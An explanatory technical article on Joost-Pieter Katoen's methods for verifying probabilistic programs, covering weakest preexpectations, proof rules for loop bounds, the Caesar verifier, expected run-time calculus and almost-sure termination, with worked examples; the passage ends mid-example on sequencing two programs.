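# Joost-Pieter Katoen on verifying probabilistic programs: weakest preexpectations and expected run-times

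## Probabilistic programs and Katoen's case for verifying them

A probabilistic program is a program that can draw random values as it runs. Many languages for writing such programs also let the programmer supply observed data and revise the results accordingly. Algorithm designers have written probabilistic programs for decades, to sort lists or test large numbers for primality, and statisticians now write models as probabilistic programs. Joost-Pieter Katoen, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and the University of Twente in the Netherlands, develops methods for proving facts about these programs with Benjamin Kaminski, Christoph Matheja and others. Most of the methods are calculi, which are sets of rules for working backward from the last line of a program to a formula for an average, such as the average result or running time.

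### A loop that flips a coin

Among the short programs that Katoen (2026), in *The Full Picture*, showed a conference audience is a loop that counts coin flips. In essence it reads:

```
c := 0;  x := 1;
while (x ≠ 0) {
    x := 0 [1/2] x := 1;
    c := c + 1
}
```

The first line inside the loop flips a fair coin, setting x to 0 with probability 1/2 and to 1 otherwise. The variable c counts the flips. A program's state is the values of all its variables, and an ordinary program leads from one initial state to one final state. This program may stop with c = 1 on one run and c = 4 on another. But c always has the same distribution, ending at 1 with probability 1/2, at 2 with probability 1/4, at 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Katoen therefore treats programs as "distribution transformers".

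Correctness therefore means something different for a probabilistic program. A sorting program is correct if its output is always sorted and contains the same elements as the input. The claim "the loop ends with c = 2" is false three times out of four, so a useful claim has to concern probabilities or averages. For example, the probability that c exceeds 10 is 1/1024. The expected value of c is the sum of each possible value times its probability, 1·1/2 + 2·1/4 + 3·1/8 + … = 2. A quicker way to calculate it is to notice that one flip always happens and half the time the loop then starts afresh, so the expected value E satisfies E = 1 + E/2, which gives E = 2. (Infinity also solves that equation, so a proof must establish which solution is right.) A run in which the coin never comes up 0 is possible, but it has probability zero.

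Probabilistic programs take in data through an instruction, usually called observe, that discards runs inconsistent with the data. This lets a program perform Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution and updates it on the evidence. Katoen (2022), in *Probabilistic Programming*, teaches the idea with a puzzle about a fishbowl. The bowl holds one fish, which is a goldfish or a piranha with equal probability. Someone adds a piranha, then pulls out a fish at random, and it is a piranha. The task is to find the probability that the original fish was a piranha. The probability that the original fish was a piranha and the catch is a piranha is 1/2, because the catch is then certain to be one. The probability that the original was a goldfish and the catch is a piranha is 1/4, because the catch is then a piranha half the time. The answer is therefore 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

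A Bayesian network, an older way of writing such models, is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. In his lecture, Katoen gives the example of the Windows 95 printer troubleshooter and asks how likely a garbled printout is, given that the file is fine and the page is in portrait format. One can turn any such network into a program without loops that draws a random value for each quantity in turn, following the order of the arrows. In a tutorial abstract on ETAPS's page *Joost-Pieter Katoen*, he calls Bayesian networks "simple instances" of probabilistic programs.

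"Machine-learning code" in this field means a statistical model that a person has written as a program, with an algorithm that fits it to data, rather than the learned weights of a neural network. Some programs combine the two. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel, 2018) compares two languages, Edward and Pyro, in which a programmer can place neural networks inside a probabilistic model or put a distribution on a network's weights. Katoen's calculi, however, work on program text, and most of the network's behaviour in such a program depends on numbers that are set later, during training.

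### Reasoning backwards

The calculi go back to Edsger Dijkstra, who proposed in the 1970s to read programs from the end. Given a condition that should hold when a program stops, the weakest precondition is the most permissive condition on the initial state that guarantees the program stops and the desired condition then holds. For the instruction x := x + 1 and the desired result x > 5, replacing x with x + 1 gives x + 1 > 5, so the weakest precondition is x > 4. For two instructions in a row, one finds the weakest precondition of the second and uses it as the desired result of the first. This covers every initial state without running the program.

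Dijkstra's conditions are either true or false. In a 2005 book that builds on earlier work by Dexter Kozen, Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan replaced them with numbers. The desired result becomes a quantity, and working backwards gives its expected value from each initial state. Without the first line of the coin program, c and x can start with any values. The expected final value of c is then its initial value plus 2 if x does not start at 0, and its initial value if x does.

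Katoen encountered Dijkstra's method early in his career. After his master's degree, he spent two years in Eindhoven with Martin Rem, who was by Katoen's count one of only four doctoral students to graduate with Dijkstra. He told Kaminski (2023), in *On Research with Joost-Pieter Katoen*, that he found the calculi "pretty abstract" at the time and never expected to work on them. His 1996 doctorate was on models of concurrency. He then moved to model checking, in which an algorithm explores all the states of a model to check whether a property holds. His models were mostly finite Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and Markov decision processes, which add choices with no assigned probabilities.

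Even the coin program is too large for an exhaustive search of that kind, because c has no upper limit and so there are infinitely many states. The formula c + 2 covers all of them. This step from finite models to symbolic descriptions of infinite ones attracted Katoen when he read McIver and Morgan's book. He visited them in 2009, and co-supervised a PhD student and wrote papers with them. One paper, at the 2010 Static Analysis Symposium, was about generating loop invariants automatically. A loop invariant here is a guessed function of the state that bounds the value of a whole loop, provided that a check of a single pass confirms the guess. Without automatic generation, someone has to supply the "c + 2" by hand.

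Katoen still felt that he did not fully understand what the backward calculation produced. He told Kaminski that the group "invested quite a bit" in an operational interpretation, which connected the new subject to the one he already knew. It involves describing the program as a machine that moves from state to state, in effect a Markov model with possibly infinitely many states, and showing that the number from the calculus is the average payoff of a walk through that model.

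### The case for proof

Katoen put his argument to a wider public in 2018, when the European Research Council awarded him an Advanced Grant, worth 2.5 million euros according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. The project, FRAPPANT, ran from November 2018 to October 2024. He argued that important systems depend on probabilistic programs, which are short but hard to understand, and that these programs need proofs because simulation cannot settle whether they are right.

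For the first step, the University of Twente's *Making 'uncertain software' predictable* (10 April 2018) gives the examples of the autonomous robot and the self-driving car, which "will rely on it for its driving behaviour". The project abstract, on RWTH Aachen University's page *FRAPPANT*, uses the present tense and says the programs "steer autonomous robots and self-driving cars". The danger Katoen has in mind in these texts is a programming error in a machine that people's safety depends on.

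His own teaching material supports the claim about importance better than the claim about cars. The 2022 lecture focuses on two applications. The first is the United Nations system for detecting nuclear tests, which had been missing nearly a third of the seismic events of interest, while about half of the events it reported were spurious. A probabilistic program called NETVISA cut the missed events by 60 percent without adding false alarms, and the UN switched to it in 2018. The second is Scenic, a language for describing random street scenes, from which users generate images to train a neural network that recognises vehicles. When 5 percent of 5,000 training images came from difficult Scenic scenes, the network's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) on a difficult test set rose from 62.8 to 68.9 percent, though the error margins overlapped. Scenic does not control cars,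 so a mistake in a Scenic program would spoil training data rather than directly cause a collision. FRAPPANT was also meant to try its techniques on autonomous robots, but the results in its last periodic report, CORDIS's *Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*, concern randomised algorithms, termination, Bayesian networks and verification tools, and include nothing on robots.

The second step is easier to accept. Take another program from the 2026 talk, a method of John von Neumann's for getting a fair coin out of a biased one:

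```
while (x = y) {
    x := 0 [p] x := 1;
    y := 0 [p] y := 1
}
```

If x and y start equal, the program flips the biased coin twice per round and stops when the two results differ. The outcomes 0 then 1 and 1 then 0 both have probability p(1 − p), so x is equally likely to end as 0 or 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Few readers would see that from the code alone, and a simulation can only try particular values of p, while this argument covers all of them. Even deciding whether a probabilistic program stops with probability one is, in general, harder than the halting problem for ordinary programs.

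Katoen complained in 2018 that one does not know when to stop simulating, and that under extreme conditions the runs give no guarantee. The first complaint is too strong as it stands, because a tester who can name a tolerable failure rate can calculate how many runs are needed, as Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025) do in *ProbTest*. If a program violates some check with probability p, then k independent runs all miss the violation with probability roughly (1 − p)^k, and the tester picks the smallest k that makes this small enough. Catching a failure rate of 1 percent with probability 98 percent takes 390 runs, and catching a rate of 1 in 1,024 takes 4,004. Statistical model checking, an older technique, also fixes sample sizes in advance.

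The second complaint still holds, as the same formula shows. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the tester would need about 3.9 billion runs for a single input. Christensen and colleagues also assume that the program finishes in finite average time, which a tester cannot establish by watching runs finish. A proof can help with rare failures, all inputs at once, unknown parameters and termination in ways that more computing time cannot.

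### Bugs, and where they sit

After describing the difficulty, the FRAPPANT abstract concludes that "Bugs thus easily occur." Independent evidence supports this, but much of it concerns the systems that run probabilistic programs rather than the programs themselves. *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* (Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues, 2018) studied Edward, Pyro and the mature, widely used statistical language Stan. These systems take a user's model and compute the answer, nearly always approximately, by random sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution. Among 856 candidate changes to their source code, the study identified 118 fixes of bugs specific to probabilistic inference, including 35 for accuracy bugs, which gave wrong but plausible results.

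They then built a tool that generates small random models, runs them on all three systems and compares the answers. It found 67 new bugs, of which 54 were mishandled dimensions or boundary values and only 5 were accuracy bugs. The low number of accuracy bugs could mean either that earlier fixes had removed most of them or that automated testing is worse at finding them.

In one of their cases, the data followed the rule y = 7x exactly, and the model had to recover the factor 7. Edward, Pyro and an older system called BUGS gave an average close to 7, but Stan gave one close to 1. The user's program did not declare that a second variable was valid only between 0 and 1, and Stan's sampler used values outside that range. Stan printed warnings but kept running. When the limits were declared, it gave 7.

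A weakest-precondition proof would probably not have helped here. It treats the program as mathematics, in which the variable cannot leave its range, so it would have certified the right answer even though Stan printed the wrong one. Removing errors of this sort by proof requires verifying the inference system itself rather than the user's program. A 2018 talk at POPL, a programming-languages conference, proposed doing this because such systems are "infamously difficult to test": any particular set of runs can make a correct system look faulty or a faulty one look correct. The generator that Dutta and colleagues built also cannot produce while loops, which Katoen's methods mostly deal with.

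In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) make the best case for testing the user's own programs. They turned a popular statistics textbook's advice, much of which relies on the analyst judging a plot by eye, into 17 automatic checks. One check generates artificial data from known parameter values and tests whether the model recovers them. Another tests whether the data changed the prior distribution at all. They applied the checks to 59 models, in 123 combinations, and repeated each combination 200 times. Only 6 combinations, all with complicated models, passed on some runs and failed on others, which suggests that randomness is no great obstacle to routine testing.

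Their work also points to a difficulty for proof, which needs a precise statement of what the program should compute. People tend to fit models to data exactly where no such statement exists. Many serious errors are mismatches between the model and the world. Jarma and colleagues recall a 2014 analysis of gene activity in which the laboratory batches coincided with the species under comparison, so a difference between batches could be mistaken for a difference between species. Verifying the code would not have revealed this problem.

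Still, the study shows that the checks run reliably and can distinguish good versions of a model from bad ones, some of which the researchers made for the purpose. It does not measure how many unknown errors the checks miss, and the researchers warn of "a quietly wrong posterior with a plausible mean". Neither they nor Dutta's team counted mistakes in probabilistic programs that people rely on, so nobody can yet quantify "easily". For a typical data-analysis model, with no loops and no agreed specification, testing looks like the better place to start. Katoen's argument is much stronger for random samplers, randomised algorithms and protocols, where one can state the correct distribution exactly.

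In his newest statement of the case, on the page for his 2025/26 course, Katoen also argues from the nature of the programs, without mentioning vehicles. He concludes from their distributions over outputs and odd termination behaviour that they need formal reasoning "even more so than ordinary programs" (RWTH Aachen University, 2025).

FRAPPANT's successor, VERIPROB, was a smaller European grant for turning the group's proof-checking tool, Caesar, into something industry could use. Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Joost-Pieter Katoen* dates it to 2024–2026. The plan on CORDIS included support for Stan, which would have let Caesar read models that working statisticians write. According to the results on CORDIS, the group built a prototype translation from Stan into Caesar's input language and began to prove the translation correct, but left its full integration for later. The project also commissioned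 a market study, which recommended distributed systems and digital infrastructure as a first market.

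## Weakest preexpectations: computing expected values backwards through a program

The backward calculation starts from a quantity whose average we want, such as the number of flips in the coin program. McIver and Morgan called such a quantity an expectation, meaning a function that gives each program state a non-negative number or infinity. Despite its name, an expectation is not itself an average. For example, x² + y² and the constant 1 are both expectations. The expectation we want to average over the final states is called the postexpectation.

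For a program C and a postexpectation f, the weakest preexpectation wp⟦C⟧(f) is a second expectation, which one evaluates before the program runs. Its value in an initial state s is the average value of f after C has run from s. Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Aiming Low Is Harder*, define it as a sum over all final states t:

wp⟦C⟧(f)(s) = Σₜ μ(t) · f(t)

Here μ(t) is the probability that C, started in s, stops in t. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that C never stops. A run that never stops has no final state, so it contributes nothing.

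McIver and Morgan, building on a logic that Kozen devised in the 1980s, worked almost exclusively with quantities that have a fixed upper bound. The Aachen group dropped that restriction because a counter like c has no upper bound. The quantities must still be non-negative, although Kaminski (2019) developed a more elaborate calculus for quantities of either sign in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*.

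Weakest preexpectations also give probabilities, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a function that is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. For the event that x equals 10, this function is written [x = 10]. *Dijkstra Goes Random* (Katoen, 2024) uses a program that adds 5 to x with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets x to 10. Averaging the two outcomes, x + 5 with weight 4/5 and 10 with weight 1/5, gives an expected final value of 4x/5 + 6. To get the chance of ending at 10, one takes [x = 10] as the postexpectation instead. The first branch contributes 4/5 if x starts at 5 and 0 otherwise, and the second always contributes 1/5, so the probability is 1 if x starts at 5 and 1/5 otherwise. With the constant 1 as postexpectation, wp gives the probability that the program stops.

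### One rule for each instruction

| Instruction | wp for the postexpectation f |
| --- | --- |
| skip (do nothing) | f |
| x := E | f with E in place of x |
| x :≈ μ (draw x from μ) | sum over all values v of: probability of v, times f with v in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | wp⟦C₁⟧(wp⟦C₂⟧(f)) |
| C₁ [p] C₂ | p · wp⟦C₁⟧(f) + (1 − p) · wp⟦C₂⟧(f) |
| if (φ) C₁ else C₂ | [φ] · wp⟦C₁⟧(f) + [not φ] · wp⟦C₂⟧(f) |
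| while (φ) C | the least X such that X = [not φ] · f + [φ] · wp⟦C⟧(X) |

Without loops, applying the rules is bookkeeping. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2018), in *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?*, give this example, in which the angle brackets hold the possible values and the fractions are their probabilities:

```
c :≈ 1/3·⟨0⟩ + 2/3·⟨1⟩;
if (c = 0) {
    x :≈ 1/2·⟨5⟩ + 1/6·⟨y+1⟩ + 1/3·⟨y−1⟩
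} else { skip }
```

The postexpectation is x + c. Assume that x starts at 0 or more and y at 1 or more, so that x + c cannot be negative. The calculation begins at the bottom:

- The else branch does nothing, so its result is x + c.
- The random assignment to x gives 1/2 · (5 + c) + 1/6 · (y + 1 + c) + 1/3 · (y − 1 + c), which simplifies to y/2 + 7/3 + c.
- The conditional combines them into [c = 0] · (y/2 + 7/3 + c) + [c ≠ 0] · (x + c).
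- The first line sets c to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 1 with probability 2/3, which gives 1/3 · (y/2 + 7/3) + 2/3 · (x + 1).

If x starts at 0, this equals (3y + 26)/18, the answer that Batz and colleagues print. For any other initial value of x, the printed answer is too small by 2x/3. The program leaves x unchanged with probability 2/3, so the result must include the term 2x/3.

### Why a loop is a least fixed point

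The rule for loops is harder, because X appears on both sides of the equation. Take a loop that adds 1 to c on heads and stops on tails:

```
while (running) {
    c := c + 1 [1/2] running := false
}
```

This loop counts only the heads, whereas the earlier coin program also counted the last flip. The postexpectation is c. Φ(X) denotes the right-hand side of the loop equation, which is the effect of one pass through the body when X is the value of everything that follows. If the loop has stopped, Φ(X) is c. If it is running, Φ(X) is the average of two values of X, one with c increased by 1 and one with running set to false.

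Applying Φ n times to X = 0 gives the part of the average that comes from runs finishing within n checks of the loop condition. When the loop is running and c starts at 0, the values are 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 11/16, 13/16, …, rising towards 1. Their limit is a fixed point of Φ, meaning that it solves X = Φ(X).

The equation has other solutions, such as c + 1 + 2ᶜ while the loop is running and c once it has stopped. Applying Φ turns the running value into the average of c + 2 + 2ᶜ⁺¹ and c, which is c + 1 + 2ᶜ again. But the sequence starts at 0, below every solution, and Φ preserves order, so the sequence never exceeds any solution. Its limit is therefore the least solution, which is the expected value.

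### Upper bounds from a single pass

Park induction, named after the computer scientist David Park, establishes upper bounds without computing infinitely many passes or recognising the limit of a sequence, which takes ingenuity. One guesses an expectation I and checks that Φ(I) ≤ I in every state. If so, I is an upper bound on the expected value of the whole loop.

The guess c + 1 fails for the coin loop because it still adds 1 after the loop has stopped, when no more heads can come. While the loop is running, one pass gives the average of c + 2 and c + 1, which is c + 1.5, more than the guess. The corrected guess, c + [running], adds 1 only while the loop is running. One pass then gives the average of c + 2 and c, which is c + 1 and matches the guess. In stopped states, the guess and the result of a pass both equal c. So the expected final value is at most c + 1 if the loop is running at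 the start.

The rejected guess c + 1 was a true upper bound. A failed check shows only that Park's rule cannot prove the bound from that guess, and the user has to find a sharper formula or a stronger rule. One stronger rule is k-induction, which *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) uses alongside Park's. In each state, k-induction takes the smaller of the guess and the result of one pass, then makes another pass from those values. For c + 1, the smaller value is c + 1 while running and c when stopped, which is the corrected guess, and the second pass succeeds. More rounds make the rule stronger, but some true bounds still fail however many rounds are used.

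### Why lower bounds need more

A claim that a program succeeds with probability at least 99 percent is a lower bound, so verification needs these too. The obvious mirror image of Park's rule would accept a guess I as a lower bound whenever I ≤ Φ(I). It is wrong. Hark and colleagues show this with a loop that does nothing forever:

```
while (true) { skip }
```

Let the postexpectation be 1, so that wp is the probability of stopping, which is 0. One pass changes nothing, so Φ(X) = X for every X. The guess 1 passes the check, though it is as far from the truth as a probability can be. (It is the right answer for the weakest liberal preexpectation, which counts endless runs as one, and for that quantity the mirrored rule is sound.)

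The mirrored check can accept a false lower bound even when a loop stops with probability one. For the coin loop, it accepts the false solution c + 1 + 2ᶜ. After n passes, the calculation combines the true value of c on finished runs with the guess on unfinished ones. From c = 0, the chance of still running is 1/2ⁿ, but the guess then includes the term 2ⁿ, so the unfinished runs always contribute an extra 1. A lower bound is safe only if the contribution from unfinished runs tends to zero as n grows. An upper bound doesn't need this condition, because dropping a non-negative amount only lowers the total.

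Hark and colleagues repair the rule with conditions that guarantee this. The loop body must stop with probability one, the guess and the postexpectation must be finite in every state, and one of these must also hold:

- The number of passes has a fixed limit from each initial state, and the guess remains finite under repeated passes.
- The average number of passes is finite from every initial state, the guess equals the postexpectation once the loop has stopped, Φ(I) is finite, and the expected size of the change in the guess during one pass never exceeds some constant.
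- The loop stops with probability one, and both the guess and the postexpectation stay below a fixed ceiling.

McIver and Morgan already had the last rule. The middle one handles the coin loop, which makes two passes on average. The guess c + [running] goes up by 1 on heads and down by 1 on tails, so the expected size of its change is 1. The guess is therefore a lower bound as well as an upper bound, and the answer is exactly c + 1. For the false guess, the expected size of the change is 1 + 2ᶜ, which has no constant bound. The middle rule also requires a separate proof that the average number of passes is finite, and the expected run-time transformer is the natural tool for that.

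In computability theory, by contrast, upper bounds are harder than lower bounds. Kaminski proved that a computer can list all valid lower bounds on expected values, though it cannot decide whether a given bound is valid, and that no computer can list all valid upper bounds. Unrolling a loop produces ever better lower bounds and eventually refutes any false upper bound. Park's rule is attractive because a correct guess can replace the infinite search with one inequality, but the rule doesn't help find that guess.

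### What completeness promises

The right formula also might not exist in any language that a tool could read. Even short programs can produce irrational probabilities. Katoen gives a loop that starts with x = 1 and, while x is positive, adds 2 or subtracts 1 with equal probability. It stops with probability (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Another of his programs, in which every loop has a limit, returns 1 with probability 1/π.

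In 2021 Batz, Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja found a language of formulas that can express the weakest preexpectation whenever it can express the postexpectation, even for programs with loops. It combines arithmetic and yes/no conditions with suprema and infima, which are roughly the largest and smallest values over all choices of a variable. The square root of y, for instance, is the supremum of all x with x · x < y. Stephen Cook established the corresponding result for ordinary programs in 1978.

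This is called relative completeness, meaning that verification would be decidable given an oracle that could always tell whether one formula is at most another. No algorithm can do this for the whole language. The theorem shows that every true bound can be expressed, but not that a solver will confirm it or that anyone will find a convenient loop invariant.

### Caesar: from a program to a question for a solver

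The Aachen group's tool Caesar automates the checking. Users write the program, its specification and the proof rule together in a language called HeyVL. The keyword `coproc` marks an upper bound and `proc` a lower bound. For the coin loop, a user gives c as the postexpectation and the initial value of c plus 1 as the bound, and annotates the loop with an invariant.

Core HeyVL has no loops, so Caesar replaces each loop with statements that encode the chosen proof rule. It then works backwards through the result to get a formula in HeyLo, a logic whose formulas evaluate to numbers. Caesar simplifies this formula and translates it for Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. The translation represents each number as a real number and a marker for infinity. In effect, Z3 searches for a state that breaks the required inequality. With the invariant c +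 1 it finds one, since c + 1.5 > c + 1 while the loop is running. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, show the editor marking this invariant as possibly "not inductive". If Z3 fails to reach an answer, Caesar reports the result as unknown.

The published case studies are mostly protocols and random processes, the sort of programs for which Katoen's case for proof is strongest. The bounded retransmission protocol, for example, sends a file in packets and gives up when a packet has failed too often. Caesar's specification bounds the probability of giving up by 1 − (1 − 0.01ᵐ)ⁿ, for n packets and at most m attempts each. With three attempts and 1,000 packets, that is about one in a thousand. Researchers have also used Caesar to prove exact success probabilities for Michael Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol, which decides who may use a shared resource, and to prove that Ben-Or's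 consensus protocol stops with probability one under a fairness assumption.

When a proof fails, a counterexample from Z3 is of limited use because it gives only an initial state, while the error may come from several random branches whose combined probability is too high. In *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing*, Schröer, Haase and Katoen (2025) have Caesar remove statements and test what remains. One example program builds a number from 0 to 3 out of two fair coin flips. Its specification incorrectly bounds the probability of getting 2 or more by 1/3, when the true probability is 1/2. The failure remains after Caesar removes the assignment that sets the higher bit to 0, which narrows down where the user should look.

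Slicing a successful proof can be just as useful. Schröer and colleagues verify a faulty program for picking one of n items at random. At each step i, the program replaces its current choice with probability 1/n when it should use 1/i. It still satisfies the specification, which requires each item to be picked with probability at most 1/n. Slicing with Caesar shows that a single pass would satisfy it too, which suggests that the specification is too weak. With ten items, the faulty program picks nothing with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent.

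### Larger formulas and missing invariants

Caesar's formulas can grow quickly. Basgöze and colleagues give the example of a program that goes through an array of N numbers and flips a coin for each positive one, setting x to 0 on heads. Listing every pattern of positive and non-positive entries takes 2ᴺ cases, but the expected final value of x depends only on how many entries are positive. They instead use a decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests in which different paths can share the same continuation. For this program, the diagram's size grows only with the square of N.

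A solver can also prune paths whose conditions contradict each other. In one example with a loop limit of 40, pruning reduced the diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. The resulting tool, DDSolve, brings large gains on big problems with regular structure. It raised the feasible size of Rabin's protocol from 5 participants to 25 and that of array programs from 5 entries to hundreds. Caesar remained faster on most of its own original test programs, finishing within 0.1 seconds, less time than DDSolve took to start. It was also faster on an array-shifting program whose diagram DDSolve could not prune. Pruning often takes too much computation when formulas multiply variables together.

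These measurements are weak evidence about programs in general. Schröer and colleagues included no new speed comparison in their 2026 paper because the field has no stable set of benchmarks for this kind of proof. They report that Caesar answers almost instantly on most of the cases the group has tried, and that running times depend heavily on the program and the proof rule. Caesar's basic loop checks are decidable for linear programs and linear formulas, but this guarantee does not extend to all programs.

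The user still has to supply the specification, choose a proof rule for each loop and, in most cases, write the invariant. Caesar warns about unsound combinations, such as using Park induction to prove a lower bound on wp. Some programs search for invariants automatically, often for restricted classes of loops. Schröer and colleagues plan to build such methods into Caesar and to have language models suggest invariants. Using language models this way is sensible even though they make mistakes, at least for upper bounds, because Park's check rejects every false bound. For lower bounds, Caesar would also have to check the side conditions.

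## Expected run-time and termination

Kaminski, Katoen and colleagues (2016) built the expected run-time transformer (ert) in *Weakest Precondition Reasoning for Expected Run–Times of Probabilistic Programs* to prove side conditions such as a finite average number of passes. Like wp, ert works backwards through the program text, but it adds up steps. In his lectures, Katoen says the aim is to reason about run-times in the source code and not "descend" into the underlying probabilistic model.

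### What counts as a step

An assignment, a skip, and a check of an `if` or loop condition each take one step. Drawing a random value is part of the assignment and adds no steps. The researchers chose these step counts for simplicity. With small changes to the rules, one can count only loop passes, for example, or add steps for drawing from a larger distribution.

In ert⟦C⟧(f), f is the run-time of whatever follows C. It depends on the state in which C stops, because a later loop may take longer for a larger x. Setting f to 0 gives the run-time of C by itself.

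| Instruction | ert when f is the run-time of what follows |
| --- | --- |
| empty (no instruction at all) | f |
| skip | 1 + f |
| x :≈ μ (draw x from μ) | 1 + sum over all values v of: probability of v, times f with v in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | ert⟦C₁⟧(ert⟦C₂⟧(f)) |
| if (φ) C₁ else C₂ | 1 + [φ] · ert⟦C₁⟧(f) + [not φ] · ert⟦C₂⟧(f) |
| non-deterministic choice of C₁ or C₂ | the larger of ert⟦C₁⟧(f) and ert⟦C₂⟧(f) |
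| while (φ) C | the least X such that X = 1 + [not φ] · f + [φ] · ert⟦C⟧(X) |

If the condition is a coin flip, the probabilities of true and false replace the two brackets. For example, a program might flip a fair coin, record a success on heads, and on tails flip again and record the second result. Half the runs take two steps and half take three, so the rules give an expected run-time of 2.5 steps.

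A non-deterministic choice has no probabilities, and ert uses the run-time of the slower option. Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2020), in *Expected Runtime Analysis by Program Verification*, give a program that non-deterministically sets x to 3 or 5 and then counts down to 0. The program takes 8 steps from 3 and 12 from 5, so ert gives 12.

Adding a step counter to a program and using wp to find the counter's expected final value gives the wrong expected run-time when the program may run forever. For `while (true) { skip }`, wp gives 0, as it does for any quantity. ert gives infinity, because each pass takes two steps, so the expected run-time X satisfies X = 2 + X, which only infinity solves. For a program that flips a coin, stops on heads and loops forever on tails, the counter method gives an average of half a step, although the expected run-time is infinite.

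The counter gives the right answer only if someone has already proved that the program stops with probability one. A finite ert proves this by itself, because any positive chance of an endless run makes the average infinite. The two calculi are still closely related. For programs without non-deterministic choice,

ert⟦C⟧(f) = ert⟦C⟧(0) + wp⟦C⟧(f)

The total is the time C takes plus the expected time of what follows. This equation can fail when there is non-deterministic choice, because the option that makes C slowest may not be the one that makes the rest slowest.

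Kaminski and colleagues showed that the rules are sound by giving ert an operational interpretation like the one for wp, with a reward of 1 for every step, and proving that the expected total reward equals ert in every initial state. They also compared ert with Hanne Riis Nielson's 1987 logic for the run-times of programs without randomness. For these programs, ert is as tight as any bound in Nielson's logic, up to a constant factor.

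### The fair-coin loop, from above and below

The simplest loop to try this on flips a coin until it gets a 0:

```
while (c = 1) {
    c :≈ 1/2·⟨0⟩ + 1/2·⟨1⟩
}
```

Guess the run-time 1 + [c = 1] · 4, which is 5 if c starts at 1 and 1 otherwise. Park's check carries over from wp. If c is 1, a pass costs one step for the condition and one for the draw, and then the guess is 1 half the time and 5 half the time. That makes 1 + 1 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 5 = 5, which matches. If c is anything else, only the check of the condition remains, and 1 matches too. So the loop takes at most 5 steps on average from c = 1. (Setting c to 1 beforehand would add a sixth.)

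A looser guess is still useful. If we had guessed 11 for c = 1, one pass would give 8, which is less than 11 and so proves that 11 is a valid bound. 8 is also a valid bound, and repeating the calculation gives 6.5, then 5.75, and so on down towards 5.

For the lower bound, Kaminski and colleagues use a sequence of guesses I₀, I₁, I₂, …, one for each number of passes. I₀ must be at most what one pass gives when everything after it counts as 0, and each later guess at most what one pass gives from the guess before it. The limit of the sequence is then a lower bound. For the coin loop they take

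Iₙ = 1 + [c = 1] · (4 − 3/2ⁿ)

When c starts at 1, the values are 2, 3.5, 4.25, 4.625, …, which are the average numbers of steps if the loop is cut off after one pass, two passes and so on. They approach 5, so the expected run-time is exactly 5. Because the sequence starts from 0, it can't introduce a false value for the unfinished runs, and the rule needs no side conditions. It does require a formula that holds for every n. The researchers found one here by writing aₙ for the unknown part, which reduces the check to a₀ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = 2 + aₙ/2, and solving this recurrence.

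### Collecting coupons

A harder test is the coupon collector's problem. Each box of cereal contains one of N coupons, all equally likely, and the collector wants a full set. As a program:

```
cp := [0, …, 0];  i := 1;  x := N;
while (x > 0) {
    while (cp[i] ≠ 0) { i :≈ uniform(1, N) };
    cp[i] := 1;  x := x − 1
}
```

The array cp records which coupons the collector has, and x is the number still missing. The inner loop draws coupons until it finds a new one. Kaminski and colleagues prove that the program takes exactly 4 + 2N(2 + H(N−1)) steps on average, where H(N−1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1). That is 16 steps for N = 2 and about 100.6 for N = 10. For large N, the average grows like N log N.

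The 4 comes from the first three assignments and the last check of the outer loop. The 4N comes from the N rounds, each of which has one check of the outer condition, one last check of the inner condition and two assignments. The remaining term comes from the draws. With k coupons in hand, a draw finds a new one with probability (N − k)/N, so finding one takes N/(N − k) draws on average, and each draw takes two steps. Adding these steps up for k from 1 to N − 1 gives 2N · H(N−1). The sum starts at k = 1 because the program takes coupon 1 without drawing, so it makes one draw fewer than a real collector would.

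The proof in the calculus is much longer than this. It needs an invariant for each loop, and the inner loop's invariant has to work for an arbitrary f, since the rest of the outer loop runs after the inner loop. But each step is a substitution or a comparison of two formulas, and nobody has to judge whether the informal argument about draws fits the code.

### Two kinds of termination

An ordinary program stops if and only if its run-time is finite. For probabilistic programs, this splits into two properties. Almost-sure termination means that the program stops with probability one. Positive almost-sure termination means that its expected run-time is finite, which is stronger. The coin loop has both, even though one of its possible runs never ends. The symmetric random walk has only the weaker one:

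```
x := 10;
while (x > 0) {
    x :≈ 1/2·⟨x−1⟩ + 1/2·⟨x+1⟩
}
```

The walk reaches 0 with probability one, but the average number of moves is infinite. Let h be the average number of moves it takes to get one place lower. Half the time, the first move does this. Otherwise, the walk is one place higher than it began and has to go down two places, which takes another 2h moves on average. So h = 1 + 1/2 · 2h = 1 + h, which no finite number satisfies.

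Small changes to the probabilities matter a great deal here. If the walk moves down with probability 0.51, it takes 500 moves on average to get from 10 to 0. With probability 0.49, it has about a 33 percent chance of never reaching 0.

Positive termination also fails to survive putting programs in sequence. The first of these two programs doubles x with every coin flip, and the second counts x down:

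```
c := 1;  x := 1;
while (c = 1) {
    x := 2x;
    c :≈ 1/2·⟨0⟩ + 1/2·⟨1⟩
}
```

```
while (x > 0) { x := x − 1 }
```

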